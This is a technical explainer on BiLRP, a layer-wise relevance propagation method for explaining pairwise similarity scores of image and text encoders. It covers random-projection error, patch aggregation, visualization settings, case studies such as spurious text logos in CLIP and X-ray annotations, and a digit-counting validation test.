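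A random projection works because its errors cancel on average. Let P be a matrix with k rows and h columns, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/k. The shortened embeddings are Pφ(x) and Pφ(x'), and their dot product is

ŷ = φ(x)ᵀ PᵀP φ(x')

The average of PᵀP over all random draws is the identity matrix, so the average of ŷ is the exact score y. *Fast and Accurate Network Embeddings via Very Sparse Random Projection* (2019) describes the related property that a random projection preserves the distances between data points.

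The same holds for every entry of the pairwise relevance matrix, provided that the projection layer uses LRP-0. Output r of the projection is the sum of the terms P_rm φ_m(x), so LRP-0 sends P_rm φ_m(x) back to embedding dimension m. A pass that starts from φ_m(x) at dimension m produces column m of the relevance factor F. Multiplying the starting relevance by P_rm multiplies that column by P_rm, because the shares in an LRP rule depend on the activations and weights but not on the relevance. The pass for output r therefore returns a weighted mixture of the columns of F. Written as matrices, the projected factors are G = F Pᵀ and G' = F' Pᵀ, and

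R̂ = G G'ᵀ = F PᵀP F'ᵀ

Averaged over the random projections, R̂ equals the exact matrix F F'ᵀ. This would no longer be true with gamma above 0 in the projection layer, because the rule would then favour embedding dimensions whose random weights happened to be positive.

In code, the projection layer isn't needed at all, because its effect can go straight into the starting vector:

```
P = random_normal(k, h) / sqrt(k)     # the same P for both inputs

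for r = 1, ..., k:
    G[:, r]  = lrp(encode, x,  start = P[r, :] * phi)
    G'[:, r] = lrp(encode, x', start = P[r, :] * phi')

R_hat = G @ transpose(G')
```

This version suits libraries such as Zennit that pass relevance backward. Code that passes slopes backward and multiplies by the input at the end should start from P[r, :] alone. Both inputs must use the same P, because with two independent projections every entry of the result would be zero on average.

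In the two-neuron example network with k = 1, each of the two weights is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The weights (1, 1) add the two columns of each factor and give [3, 2; 3, 2], which sums to 10. This is the same matrix that a single pass from the whole embedding produced earlier. The weights (1, −1) subtract the second column from the first and give [27, −18; −27, 18], which sums to 0. Reversing both signs changes neither matrix, so the average over all four choices is [15, −8; −12, 10], the exact LRP-0 matrix. A single random row gives a useless explanation, but a projection to 100 dimensions averages the matrices from 100 rows.

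### The error of a projected explanation

Each row of a Gaussian projection, whose weights come from a normal distribution, contributes the product of two normal variables. Apart from the scale factor, these variables have variances ‖φ(x)‖² and ‖φ(x')‖² and covariance y, so their product has variance ‖φ(x)‖²‖φ(x')‖² + y². Averaging k independent rows divides this by k:

Var(ŷ) = (‖φ(x)‖² ‖φ(x')‖² + y²) / k

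For embeddings of length one, y is the cosine c, and the standard error is √((1 + c²)/k), which doesn't depend on h. With a cosine of 0.5 and k = 100, the standard error is about 0.11, so a single projected explanation could easily add up to 0.4 or 0.6.

Dividing R̂ by the lengths of the projected embeddings, instead of the original ones, makes the total more accurate, because an unusually long projected embedding no longer inflates it. The standard error of the total is then about (1 − c²)/√k.

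| True cosine | k = 100, original lengths | k = 100, projected lengths | k = 400, original lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.112 | 0.075 | 0.056 |
| 0.9 | 0.135 | 0.019 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.141 | 0 | 0.071 |

This division only rescales the whole matrix, so it doesn't make the entries more accurate relative to one another. An entry is itself a dot product between row i of F and row i' of F', and the same formula applies:

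Var(R̂_ii') = (‖F_i‖² ‖F'_i'‖² + R_ii'²) / k

The error of an entry therefore depends on how much relevance its two features have in total across the embedding dimensions. Two important features that act on entirely different dimensions have an exact entry of 0, but their estimated entry has a standard error of ‖F_i‖‖F'_i'‖/√k. This affects the strongest lines in a picture most, because important features have long rows. With 256 patches per picture, a pair of pictures has 65,536 entries. If all of them were exactly 0, about 180 of the estimates would still differ from 0 by more than three standard errors.

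The type of random weight makes a small difference. Weights of +1/√k and −1/√k reduce the variance by 2 Σ_m φ_m(x)² φ_m(x')²/k compared with Gaussian weights. *Fast and Accurate Network Embeddings* uses very sparse projections, in which most weights are zero, because they are faster to apply. This speed hardly matters for BiLRP, because projecting an embedding of 8,192 numbers to 100 takes about 0.8 million multiplications, while the second convolution of VGG-16 alone takes about 600 million. Very sparse weights also increase the error when a few large embedding dimensions produce most of the score, because a row of the projection can have zero weights for all of them.

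With k = 100, a strong match between two eyes or two wheels will usually remain visible. The projection error matters more for weak entries, for the sign of entries near zero, and for comparisons between pairs whose cosines differ by less than about 0.2. It also matters in tests that compare BiLRP with another method, since the projection may cause some of the measured difference.

Repeating the calculation with new random weights shows how much the entries vary. The repeated runs can also be combined, since averaging three matrices from independent projections with k = 100 gives the same result as one projection with k = 300. Comparing ŷ with y, which the forward pass provides exactly, checks the total without any backward passes, but an accurate total doesn't guarantee accurate entries. Averages over many pairs also need at least a second projection, because pairs that share the same P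 can share its errors.

Raising k has diminishing returns, since halving the error takes four times as many passes. At a cosine of 0.5, a standard error of 0.05 requires k = 500 and one of 0.02 requires k = 3,125. Because 3,125 is more than the full embedding size of most current text and image encoders, the exact calculation would take fewer passes. Random projection is therefore most useful for large feature maps like those of VGG-16. For an encoder with about 1,000 dimensions, k = 100 cuts the number of passes by a factor of ten, but most of that saving disappears once the user needs more precision.

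### Keeping a subset of the dimensions

For a given pair of inputs, BiLRP can skip any dimension that is zero in either embedding without introducing error. If φ_m(x) is 0, the pass for dimension m starts from zero relevance and returns a column of zeros. Exact zeros occur in VGG-16's feature layers because all their activations have gone through a ReLU.

Going further and keeping only the dimensions with the largest products φ_m(x) φ_m(x') is riskier. In the example network, dimension 1 contributes 4 to the similarity score of 5. Dropping dimension 2 gives the matrix [12, −4; −6, 2], whose total is only 20% too low, but the entry for x_2 and x'_2 falls from 10 to 2. A dimension with a small product can contain large positive and negative relevance that nearly cancels, which is not visible in the forward pass.

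*Select or Project?* (2026) compares selection and random projection for a different kind of vector, the gradients that link a language model's output to its training examples. Random projection quickly reproduced the similarities between full gradients, but it wasn't the most accurate at retrieving the right examples. If the goal is to explain a score that a system already uses, the shortened embedding has to reproduce that score, even if another subset of dimensions would give more sensible matches.

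Principal component analysis finds the k directions that account for most of the variation in a sample of embeddings. Using these directions as the rows of P, without the factor 1/√k, gives an explanation with no random noise. If the embeddings vary mainly along a few directions, the result can be much closer to the exact matrix than a random projection with the same k. The error is the part of the score outside the chosen directions. It is the same in every run, so repeating the calculation doesn't reveal it. Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average embedding. For BiLRP that step should be left out, because otherwise the matrix explains the dot product of the centred embeddings, which is a different score.

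Some developers train an encoder so that the first part of its embedding also works as a shorter embedding. If a search engine stores only the first 256 numbers, 512 passes are enough to explain its score exactly. If it stores the full embedding, those passes cover only the part of the score that comes from the first 256 numbers, but the remaining columns can be added later because each column of a relevance factor comes from its own pass.

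### Summing over patches before multiplying

The matrix product in step 3 can also become a bottleneck. Two pictures of 128 × 128 pixels have 16,384² pixel pairs, or about 2.7 × 10⁸. The full matrix takes about 1 GB at four bytes per entry, even with a single score per pixel instead of one for each colour channel. Few readers need that much detail. The supplement of *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* groups the pixels into patches and adds up the relevance of all pixel pairs that connect patch I of one picture with patch I' of the other. The order of the sums can be changed:

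R_II' = Σ_i∈I Σ_i'∈I' Σ_m R_im R_i'm = Σ_m (Σ_i∈I R_im) (Σ_i'∈I' R_i'm)

The program can therefore sum the rows of each relevance factor within each patch before multiplying the factors. With patches of 8 × 8 pixels, each factor shrinks from 16,384 × 100 to 256 × 100 numbers. The product then takes about 6.6 million multiplications instead of 27 billion, and the program never builds the pixel matrix. The result is exactly the same, as it is when summing the rows for each word of a text.

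Patches also allow a different way to compute the factors. Each backward pass starts from one embedding dimension and finds the relevance of every patch. The same shares can be applied in the other direction, starting from one patch and ending with its relevance for every embedding dimension. Let v_j be the fraction of neuron j's activation that is credited to the patch. At the input, v is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it. Each layer then computes

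v_k = Σ_j (q_jk / Σ_j q_jk) v_j

where q_jk is the contribution of neuron j to neuron k under the chosen LRP rule. At the embedding, multiplying v_m by φ_m(x) gives the patch's entry in column m of F. Both directions multiply the same share matrices in a different order, so they give the same numbers. In the example network with x' = (3, 2), the first feature's shares of the two outputs are 6/4 = 1.5 and −3/1 = −3. Multiplying by the embedding (4, 1) gives 6 and −3, the first row of F'.

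A forward sweep takes about as much compute as a backward pass, and the method needs one sweep per patch or word, whatever the length of the embedding. For a pair of pictures with 256 patches each, the exact matrix at layer 31 needs 512 sweeps, compared with 16,384 backward passes. The random projection needs only 200 backward passes but gives an estimate. The saving is greatest for text. A pair of 20-token sentences needs 40 sweeps instead of 1,536 passes, which would take about three seconds at the speed Vasileiou and Eberle reported.

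The drawback is that LRP software usually works backward, so Zennit, for example, would need each rule implemented again in the forward direction. For the transformer code that adjusts gradients instead, forward-mode automatic differentiation can compute how the embedding responds to a small change along one direction of the input. Here that direction consists of the values of a single word, with all other values set to zero.

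### Reusing the factors

Storing each input's relevance factor saves the most work when a user explains many pairs. Explaining all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 images separately takes 99.9 million passes, at 200 per pair. Computing each image's factor once takes 100,000 passes, after which each pair needs only a matrix product. Vasileiou and Eberle point out the same advantage for sentences that occur in more than one pair.

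Reusing factors saves more passes as the collection grows. The corpus of astronomical tables in the 2023 study by Eberle and colleagues has 9,793 pages, and their encoder produces 110 numbers per page, few enough to make projection unnecessary. Computing one factor per page would take about 1.1 million passes, while explaining each of the 48 million pairs from scratch would take about 10.5 billion.

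All stored factors must come from the same random projection, so the matrix P or its random seed should be saved with them, along with the rules and the patch size. Changing any of these requires recomputing the factors. The score must also be a plain dot product of the two embeddings. The rotation-invariant version of VGG-16, which picks the best combination of flips and rotations for each pair of pictures, needs a separate factor for each of a picture's orientations.

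Small collections need little storage. A factor with 256 patches and 100 columns takes about 100 kB at four bytes per number, so 1,000 images need about 100 MB. A shop with a million catalogue pictures would need about 100 GB, 25 times the space of embeddings with 1,024 numbers. The shop could compute factors only for pictures that appear in search results and keep those for later queries.

### Totals and single columns

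Sometimes a user needs only the total relevance of each feature, summed over all features of the other input. Vasileiou and Eberle, for instance, add up the pair scores of each token to rank the tokens in a sentence by importance. These totals are the row sums of the matrix, and a single pass can produce them. Summing over i' gives

Σ_i' R_ii' = Σ_m R_im (Σ_i' R_i'm) = Σ_m R_im φ_m(x')

because each column of F' adds up to its embedding number when the encoder has no biases. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the columns of F, and one pass through x computes it if it starts from φ_m(x) φ_m(x') at every dimension m at once.

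In the example network, the starting vector is (1 · 4, 1 · 1) = (4, 1). The first feature receives 2 · 4 + (−1) · 1 = 7, and the second receives (−1) · 4 + 2 · 1 = −2. These are the row sums of [15, −8; −12, 10]. A pass through x' from the same starting vector gives the column sums, 3 and 2. For a pair of BERT embeddings, computing these totals takes two passes instead of 1,536 and introduces no projection error. The totals are also a better check on a random projection than the score is, because they show which features have too much or too little relevance in R̂.

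Biases make the two calculations differ slightly. The full matrix loses relevance to them in both factors, while the single pass loses it only once because it uses the other input's embedding directly.

Two passes are enough to find the matches of one chosen patch. A single pass can't show which features match, for the same reason that two heatmaps can't. A forward sweep from patch I' in x' gives its relevance F'_I'm for every embedding dimension m. A backward pass through x, starting from φ_m(x) F'_I'm, then returns the exact column of the matrix for that patch. For x'_1 in the example network, the sweep gives (6, −3), and the backward pass gives 2 · 6 + (−1) · (−3) = 15 and (−1) · 6 + 2 · (−3) = −12, the first column of the matrix. A viewer that shows a patch's matches when the user clicks on it would need only these two passes per click, even for an embedding with 65,536 dimensions.

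## Drawing the pairwise scores and reading the picture

Summing the relevance over patches of 8 × 8 pixels still leaves 65,536 scores for a pair of 128 × 128 pixel photographs. BiLRP's developers draw these scores as lines between the patches of one photograph and the patches of the other. A red line marks a pair of patches that raised the similarity score, a blue line marks a pair that lowered it, and stronger pairs get more opaque lines. Opacity also depends on several settings, which can change a reader's impression of the picture.

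### The drawing algorithm

The supplement to the preprint of *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* gives the algorithm. It uses three settings, l, h and p:

1. Sum the relevance of all pixel pairs that connect patch I of one picture with patch I' of the other.
2. Divide every patch score by the fourth root of the mean fourth power of all the patch scores.
3. Set every score between −l and l to zero, and move all other scores toward zero by l.
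4. Cap the scores at h − l in either direction and divide them by h − l, so that they lie between −1 and 1.
5. Raise the absolute value of each score to the power p. The result is the opacity of the line, which is red for a positive score and blue for a negative one.

For a normalized score r above l, steps 3 to 5 amount to

opacity = ((min(r, h) − l) / (h − l))^p

The developers used l = 0.25, h = 13 and p = 2 for ordinary photographs. With these settings, a normalized score of 2 becomes (2 − 0.25)/(13 − 0.25) = 0.137 after step 4, and squaring it gives 0.019. With p = 1, it would stay at 0.137.

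| Normalized score | Opacity with p = 2 | Opacity with p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.137 |
| 10 | 0.585 | 0.765 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 |

With p = 2, the line for the score of 2 is practically invisible. The score of 10 is five times as large, but its line is 31 times as opaque. With p = 1, the line for 10 is less than six times as opaque, and both lines are visible.

The score of 20 illustrates the cap, but it could not occur in these photographs. If one of N patch pairs has score r, the mean fourth power is at least r⁴/N, so no normalized score can exceed the fourth root of N, which is 16 for 65,536 pairs. A pair that reaches h = 13 must account for at least 13⁴/16⁴, or about 44%, of the sum of fourth powers. A picture with these settings can therefore have at most two fully opaque lines, however many strong matches the encoder found.

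### Published settings

The developers chose different settings for each collection of pictures. UFI (Unconstrained Facial Images) and LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild) contain face photographs, and UCF Sports contains video clips. The illustrations and tables come from early modern astronomy textbooks. The values in the last two columns follow from the algorithm.

| Pictures | Input size | Patch size | l | h | p | Highest possible normalized score | Opacity of a score of 2 |
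|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC 2007 photographs | 128 × 128 | 8 × 8 | 0.25 | 13 | 2 | 16 | 0.019 |
| Faces (UFI and LFW) | 64 × 64 | 4 × 4 | 0.3 | 60 | 1 | 16 | 0.028 |
| UCF Sports frames | 128 × 128 | 8 × 8 | 0.25 | 20 | 1 | 16 | 0.089 |
| Astronomy illustrations | 96 × 96 | 6 × 6 | 0.25 | 15 | 2 | 16 | 0.014 |
| Astronomy tables | 140 × 140 | 20 × 20 | 0.01 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 0.249 |

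The developers tuned l mostly to limit the number of lines drawn. They give no rule for choosing h or p, and the values differ widely. On faces, h is so far above the highest possible score that even a line with that score would have an opacity of only 0.26. Dark areas in such a picture come from many faint, overlapping lines. Ten overlapping lines at opacity 0.1 look as dark as one line at opacity 0.65, so a dark bundle can mean one strong match or many weak ones.

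### What the drawing hides

**Cancellation within a patch.** A patch score is the sum of its pixel-pair scores, so positive and negative scores can cancel. If the two features of the example network formed one patch, the matrix [15, −8; −12, 10] would become a single red line for a score of 5, hiding the negative scores, which total −20. Smaller patches show more of the scores that would otherwise cancel, but they require more lines.

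The grid can also break up a match. If an eye lies where four patches meet in both pictures, its relevance spreads over 4 × 4 = 16 lines. If the score is split evenly among them and p is 2, each line is about 256 times fainter than a single line would have been. Redrawing the picture with the grid shifted by half a patch is an easy check, and it needs no new backward passes if the program has saved the relevance for each pixel.

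Strong red lines show which patches contributed most to the similarity score, but not whether the score was high. Step 2 gives the same result if every entry of the matrix doubles, so a pair of pictures with a cosine of 0.1 can produce lines as bold as a pair with a cosine of 0.9.

The picture can hide many weak contributions that together make up most of the similarity score. The normalization divides each score by the fourth root of the mean fourth power, which depends almost entirely on the largest scores. Suppose one patch pair has a score of 100 and the other 65,535 pairs have a score of 1 each. The divisor is then about 6.25, so the large score becomes 16 and the small ones become 0.16. With l = 0.25, the small scores disappear and the picture contains one fully opaque line, which accounts for 0.15% of the similarity score (100 of 65,635).

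Real matrices are less extreme, but the bias is always in the same direction. An encoder that compares overall texture, colour or background may spread its score thinly over the whole picture, and the drawing will then emphasize the few patches that stand out. According to the preprint's supplement, contributions spread over many features can become impossible to see when p is large. So a picture with few lines is weak evidence that the encoder relies on few features.

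A caption can fix much of this. It should give the similarity score, the sum of all positive entries, the sum of all negative entries, and how much of each sum the visible lines account for. In the example above, the caption would show that the line accounts for almost nothing. The row and column totals include the weak pairs, so ordinary heatmaps of them can supplement the picture. Computing these totals takes only two passes.

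**The extent of a match.** A line connects two points, but the neurons behind the match respond to a wider region around each. *Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability* avoids lines for this reason. Its method, PAIR-X, gives each of the strongest matches its own colour and combines their pixel heatmaps into one display. This works well for a few matches but can't show a whole matrix.

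### Why two pictures are rarely comparable

The published settings give the same normalized score very different opacities. A score of 2 is almost invisible on an astronomy illustration but clearly visible on an astronomy table. The tables' coarser grid also lowers the highest possible score from 16 to 7.

Even with the same settings, line boldness can't be compared between two pictures, because step 2 uses a separate divisor for each matrix. In the example network, LRP-0 gave [15, −8; −12, 10], and LRP-gamma with gamma = 1 gave [6.6, −1.6; −2.4, 2.4]. The divisors are about 12.1 and 4.7, so the entry of 15 becomes 1.24, the entry of 6.6 becomes 1.40, and the smaller contribution would get the bolder line.

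To compare layers, encoders, LRP rules or pairs of inputs fairly by eye, all the matrices need the same divisor, for example the fourth root of the mean fourth power over all of them together, as well as the same patches, l, h and p. Matrices for dot products of different sizes should first be converted to the scale of the cosine. With separate divisors, a reader can still compare which patches match in each picture, but not how strongly they match.

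### Displays for text

A pair of 20-token sentences has only 400 scores, so a matrix can show them all, with the tokens of one text along the side, the tokens of the other along the top, and a colour in each cell. The preprint uses such matrices for pairs of six-digit sequences, with high scores in red, low scores in light red or white, and negative scores in blue. The alternative is to write the two texts side by side and draw lines between the words. Lines are easier to follow when a few pairs dominate, but Vasileiou and Eberle found the relevant pairs harder to pick out when many tokens interact.

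A study of the multilingual model mBERT shows how to read single sentence pairs. It compares explanations for a pair in English, the same pair in German, and a mixed version with one sentence in each language. In English, much of the similarity came from matching "eating" in both sentences. In German, the word "frisst" counted for less, and the model relied more on matching the article "eine" in both sentences. Other pairs contained questionable links, such as "two" with "three". In sentence pairs that the model rated as too similar, some links joined related words, such as "train" with "waiting" and "clothing" with "shirt".

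Vasileiou and Eberle computed totals by part of speech over their main benchmark, which can show whether such links are typical better than a few sentences can. They aligned the part-of-speech labels with the model's tokens and summed the relevance for every combination, such as noun with verb, keeping separate totals for positive and negative relevance. They then divided all the totals by the largest absolute total.

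For SBERT, the model that agreed best with human ratings, the largest totals came from nouns paired with nouns, with the separator marker, and with verbs. Verbs paired with verbs and nouns paired with adjectives also contributed a lot. So even the best model relied partly on pairing nouns with the separator marker, which people would not consider a match.

Totals favour common combinations. If one combination occurs 1,000 times with an average relevance of 0.02 and another occurs five times with an average of 0.8, their totals are 20 and 4. The common one looks five times as important, although each occurrence contributes one-fortieth as much. When Vasileiou and Eberle repeated the analysis with averages, different combinations stood out. These included pairs of interjections for SBERT, such as "yes" with "yes" and "no" with "no", and an interjection paired with a symbol for one BERT model,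 "nope" with a slash. Totals show which combinations drive scores across a corpus, and averages show how strongly a combination affects the score when it occurs, though averages are unreliable for rare combinations.

The same totals helped explain a drop in accuracy that the similarity scores alone could not. The rank correlation between similarity scores and human ratings was 0.47 to 0.59 when both sentences were in the same language, but 0.25 to 0.36 when they were in different languages. Noun-noun and verb-verb matches contributed less in the mixed English and German pairs than in English alone. This fits the idea that mBERT struggles to match words across languages, though the totals could also be lower because the scores were lower overall.

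A third display lists the word pairs with the highest relevance. Vasileiou and Eberle did this for 100 pairs of biomedical sentences, separately for the quarters with the highest and lowest predicted similarity. SBERT's list for the similar sentences started with repeated words, such as "up" with "up" and "leukemia" with "leukemia". SGPT, a text encoder built on the language model GPT-Neo, instead matched names of gene-regulating molecules with other words, such as "miR-223" with "regulates". They concluded that SGPT is better at matching specialist vocabulary. The evidence is thin, since each list has only five entries and SGPT's also includes "regulated" with "of". The two models' correlations with expert ratings were also close, at 0.70 for SGPT and 0.67 for SBERT.

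### Photographs

The first published BiLRP pictures explain the similarity at layer 31 of VGG-16 between everyday photographs from the Pascal VOC 2007 dataset. When a photograph was compared with itself, the lines connected eyes, noses and ears. They also connected the eyes in two different photographs of birds, and the front parts in two photographs of aeroplanes.

Other pairs had high scores for reasons a viewer would not guess. In one, the encoder matched a horse's muzzle with a sheep's head. In another, the lines led to a small white calf at the right of the first photograph, even though both photographs showed a large animal.

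These readings are plausible, but they rest on a handful of selected pairs, and the developers did not test them by changing the photographs. Covering the calf and rerunning the encoder would take one forward pass. If the score barely fell, the lines would be misleading, although BiLRP entries don't predict the exact size of the fall.

The dot product at layer 31 compares only grid cells in the same position, so the two cats in the cluttered pair may be unmatched because they were in different parts of the frame. So a missing line doesn't prove that the encoder fails to recognise two objects as the same kind of thing.

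### Narrow and broad explanations of faces

The evidence that the face explanations narrow between layers 17 and 31 also comes from very few pictures. For each collection, the developers explained one test picture paired with its most similar training picture.

To check this, the developers trained a linear classifier on the activations after each of the five pooling layers. The classifier had to distinguish 605 people in UFI, 61 people in LFW, and 111 classes in the astronomy illustrations.

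| Test accuracy | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFI faces | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| LFW faces | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Astronomy illustrations | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The explanations narrowed at layer 31 in all three collections, but the drop in accuracy from layer 17 to layer 31 ranged from 43 points on UFI to two on the illustrations. A broad explanation also doesn't guarantee a good layer, and the pictures didn't show that layers 5 and 10 would do worse than layer 17. The pictures were a reason to run the classifier experiment, which measured the size of the effect.

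### An invariance score with the wrong causes

A useful image encoder should give similar embeddings to the same scene after small changes, such as a movement or a change of angle. The developers measured this property, called invariance, with the ratio

INV = average score of nearby frames / average score of all frame pairs

Nearby frames, which came from the same UCF Sports clip and were at most five frames apart, scored higher on average than frame pairs in general, which included pairs from different clips. The ratio of the two averages rose from 2.30 at layer 5 to 2.43 at layer 17 and 4.00 at layer 31. On this evidence, layer 31 handles movement best of the three.

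The developers split the ratio into contributions from pairs of frames, then applied BiLRP to some of those pairs. In a diving clip, the lines followed the parts of the diver's rotating body, which is what the measure should reward. In a soccer clip, some lines followed the player, but a sizable part of the score came from the corner flag, which doesn't move. In a golf clip, part of the score came from a small red object in the grass.

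The developers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners. The score of 4.00 is calculated correctly, but it overstates how well the encoder handles movement, because a static object also makes neighbouring frames alike. The three clips don't show by how much. Adding up the entries in the pairwise relevance matrix for the patches around the flag would have given the flag's net contribution to the score of that frame pair.

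The developers suggest, but did not build, a better measure that would combine the explanation with optical flow, an estimate of how each part of a picture moves between frames. This measure could count only the relevance that connects a moving part with its new position.

### Rotated illustrations and a partial fix

The same problem appeared when VGG-16 compared astronomy illustrations with rotated versions. The lines connected fixed elements at the centre in one pair and at the border in another.

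Keeping the highest score over all flips and rotations, as the journal version does, only partly fixes this. In the new explanation of the first pair, some of the rotated content matched, including the letters "tic". In the second pair, the encoder still largely did not respond to the main content, such as the triangular shadow of a planet. Aligning the pictures lets the encoder compare them fairly, but doesn't make it respond to features that VGG-16 never learned to represent strongly.

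The article also doesn't report whether the new score ranks illustrations better. The highest of several scores can't be lower than the score of the unrotated pair, so unrelated pictures also become more similar. A retrieval test would have to show that related pictures gain more. The developers say a full repair would need a way to screen explanations of many pairs and a systematic method for using the findings to change the model.

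### Astronomical tables

For numerical tables, the developers built the digit-pair network instead of repairing VGG-16. Its digit detector was trained on only a few hundred labelled digits and a similar number of examples without digits. The layers that combine digits into pairs have no trained weights. They check for a second digit 8, 10 or 12 pixels to the side of the first and keep the best alignment.

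The developers took two tables that they had confirmed by hand to be similar and used BiLRP to explain each encoder's similarity score for the pair. The digit-pair network matched equal digits in the two tables, including sequences that appeared in different places. VGG-16 at layer 17 did not distinguish between digits, and part of its score came from the borders of the tables.

Because the encoder sums over the page, BiLRP links each occurrence of a digit pair in one table to every occurrence of it in the other. If "12" occurs three times in one table and four times in the other, BiLRP finds twelve links. Even two identical tables can produce many crossing lines. The lines show that the encoder compares digits, but not which cell of one table corresponds to which cell of the other.

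BiLRP's developers stress that one pair of tables was enough to reveal the difference between the encoders, while comparing scores alone would have needed many labelled pairs. A single pair can expose a flaw such as a focus on table borders, but it can't show how often the digit-pair network fails. Their later study of about 10,000 pages provides some evidence on this. Eberle and colleagues compared the network's counts of digit pairs with full annotations of a varied set of pages, and the average correlation was 0.84 for pages with few digits and 0.93 for pages with many. The digit-pair counts were also better at finding other copies of the same table than VGG-16, counts of single digits, or the detections pooled directly. These results confirm the ranking that the picture suggested, but they don't show that the borders caused VGG-16's weakness.

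### Chest X-rays and truck logos

In their August 2024 preprint, Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, an encoder adapted to medical images, in a simulated early phase of the COVID-19 pandemic. They combined X-rays from an older hospital collection, all without COVID-19, with a smaller and more varied collection from GitHub. A classifier trained on the PubMedCLIP embeddings reached a class-balanced accuracy of 88.6% overall but only 75.2% on the GitHub images, where it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative cases. BiLRP had explained the similarity between two COVID-19 X-rays without any information about their source, and its lines connected text annotations printed on both. Two further analyses agreed with this. A two-dimensional map of the embeddings grouped the images more by source than by diagnosis, and LRP heatmaps of the classifier highlighted annotations,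 which for negative cases were usually in the upper right corner. The GitHub negatives had different annotations from the hospital negatives, so the classifier often misclassified them as COVID-19. The 40% figure comes from only 25 test images, and the researchers did not test the effect of removing the text.

Researchers used a BiLRP picture to predict how changing photographs of trucks would affect a classifier, and the prediction was right. BiLRP had traced the similarity of two garbage trucks in CLIP to a text logo in the lower left corner. When the researchers inserted a similar logo into every test photograph, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and more than half of its errors were trucks mislabelled as garbage trucks. Classifiers built on SimCLR and Barlow Twins, whose BiLRP pictures did not highlight the logo, lost at most 0.3 percentage points.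 Removing the five feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text restored accuracy on the photographs with the logo to 85.0%.

In the same study, the lines for a ResNet-50 trained with class labels connected different parts of two trucks, such as the wheels of one with the roof of the other. Kauffmann and colleagues concluded that the network groups everything belonging to a class and doesn't separate the parts. But the backward pass through a ResNet-50 can also blend the features of neighbouring regions, which would produce similar lines even if the encoder did separate wheels from roofs. Comparing the columns of the relevance factors would help distinguish these explanations, because cosines near 1 between columns would suggest that the propagation rules are the cause.

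## Testing whether the scores match the model

Nobody knows the correct pairwise relevance matrix for two photographs of trucks, so if BiLRP's lines connect the wrong parts, we can't tell from the lines alone whether the error came from ResNet-50 or the backward pass. Researchers have instead tested BiLRP by training encoders on tasks where they knew which pairs should count, and by checking whether the words it ranks highest matter most to a text encoder.

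### Counting matching digits

The journal version of *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* starts with a hand-written program that counts the matches between two random sequences of six digits. The correct explanation of a count is the set of matching pairs, which can be shown in a 6 × 6 table. The researchers then trained an encoder to reproduce the count as the dot product of two embeddings.

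Each digit enters the encoder as a list of ten non-negative numbers. The lists for different digits overlap, which keeps the task from being too easy. The six lists form an input of 60 numbers, which passes through two hidden layers of 100 neurons and an embedding layer of 50. After 10,000 training steps the mean squared error was 10⁻³, so the encoder's count was typically off by about 0.03.

The developers scored all 60 × 60 pairs of input numbers with four methods and pooled the scores for each pair of digits. They measured accuracy by average cosine similarity (ACS), which is the cosine between the 36 computed scores and the 36 correct ones, averaged over many pairs of sequences.

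| Method | Score for a pair of input numbers | ACS |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Squared product of the two values | 0.31 |
| Curvature | Squared mixed second derivative | 0.30 |
| Hessian × Product | Mixed second derivative times both values | 0.77 |
| BiLRP | LRP-gamma with gamma = 0.09 | 0.89 |

The preprint of *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* describes the same test and also ranks BiLRP first, followed by Hessian × Product.

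An ACS of 0.31 is about what an uninformative table, with the same score for every pair, would get. If digits can match in any position, each of the 36 pairs matches with probability 1/10, so there are 3.6 matches on average. The cosine between the uninformative table and a correct table with n matches is √n/6, or about 0.32 for n = 3.6. Saliency can't do better because its formula doesn't involve the encoder.

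The squared cosine gives the share of a table's sum of squares that lies along the correct pattern. This share is 59% for Hessian × Product and 79% for BiLRP. By this measure, about a fifth of BiLRP's output does not correspond to the matches, even in a network with three layers.

Hessian × Product equals BiLRP with gamma = 0, so the gain from 0.77 to 0.89 comes entirely from gamma. The Hessian × Product tables contained spurious negative scores, which gamma = 0.09 greatly reduced. When the developers varied gamma from 0 to 1, the best value was small but above 0, which fits the loss of selectivity at high gamma. The article describes no separate set of sequences for choosing gamma, so 0.89 may be slightly too high. The value 0.09 is also specific to this small network and can't be used to predict the best gamma for deeper ones.

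### Equal outputs, different computations

The developers reason that the program and the trained encoder are exact functional copies, so their explanations should be the same. But LRP with gamma above 0 depends on the weights as well as on the outputs. Suppose one encoder has the single output a = x_1. Another first computes h_1 = x_1 + x_2 and h_2 = x_2 and then subtracts them, so that a = h_1 − h_2. For non-negative inputs both encoders output x_1. When both inputs are (1, 1), the similarity score is 1 for either encoder, but with gamma = 1 BiLRP returns

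[1, 0; 0, 0] for the direct encoder

[0.44, 0.22; 0.22, 0.11] for the encoder that subtracts

LRP-0 returns [1, 0; 0, 0] for both. The right matrix for the subtracting encoder depends on whether the explanation should describe the output, which never changes with x_2, or the computation, which adds x_2 and then removes it.

The trained digit encoder may do something similar. The lists for different digits overlap, so the encoder has to cancel that overlap somewhere, possibly through negative contributions from digits that don't match. ACS counts such contributions as errors even if they accurately describe the computation. A score of 0.89 therefore shows that BiLRP mostly recovers the program's reasons, but this extends to the encoder's reasons only if the encoder counts in the same way as the program.

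Attention layers have this problem too. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* builds two linear attention layers that compute the same function and differ only in the order they multiply three matrices. AttnLRP, whose rule splits relevance between the two factors of each product, scores the same inputs differently in the two layers.

### Counting shared nouns

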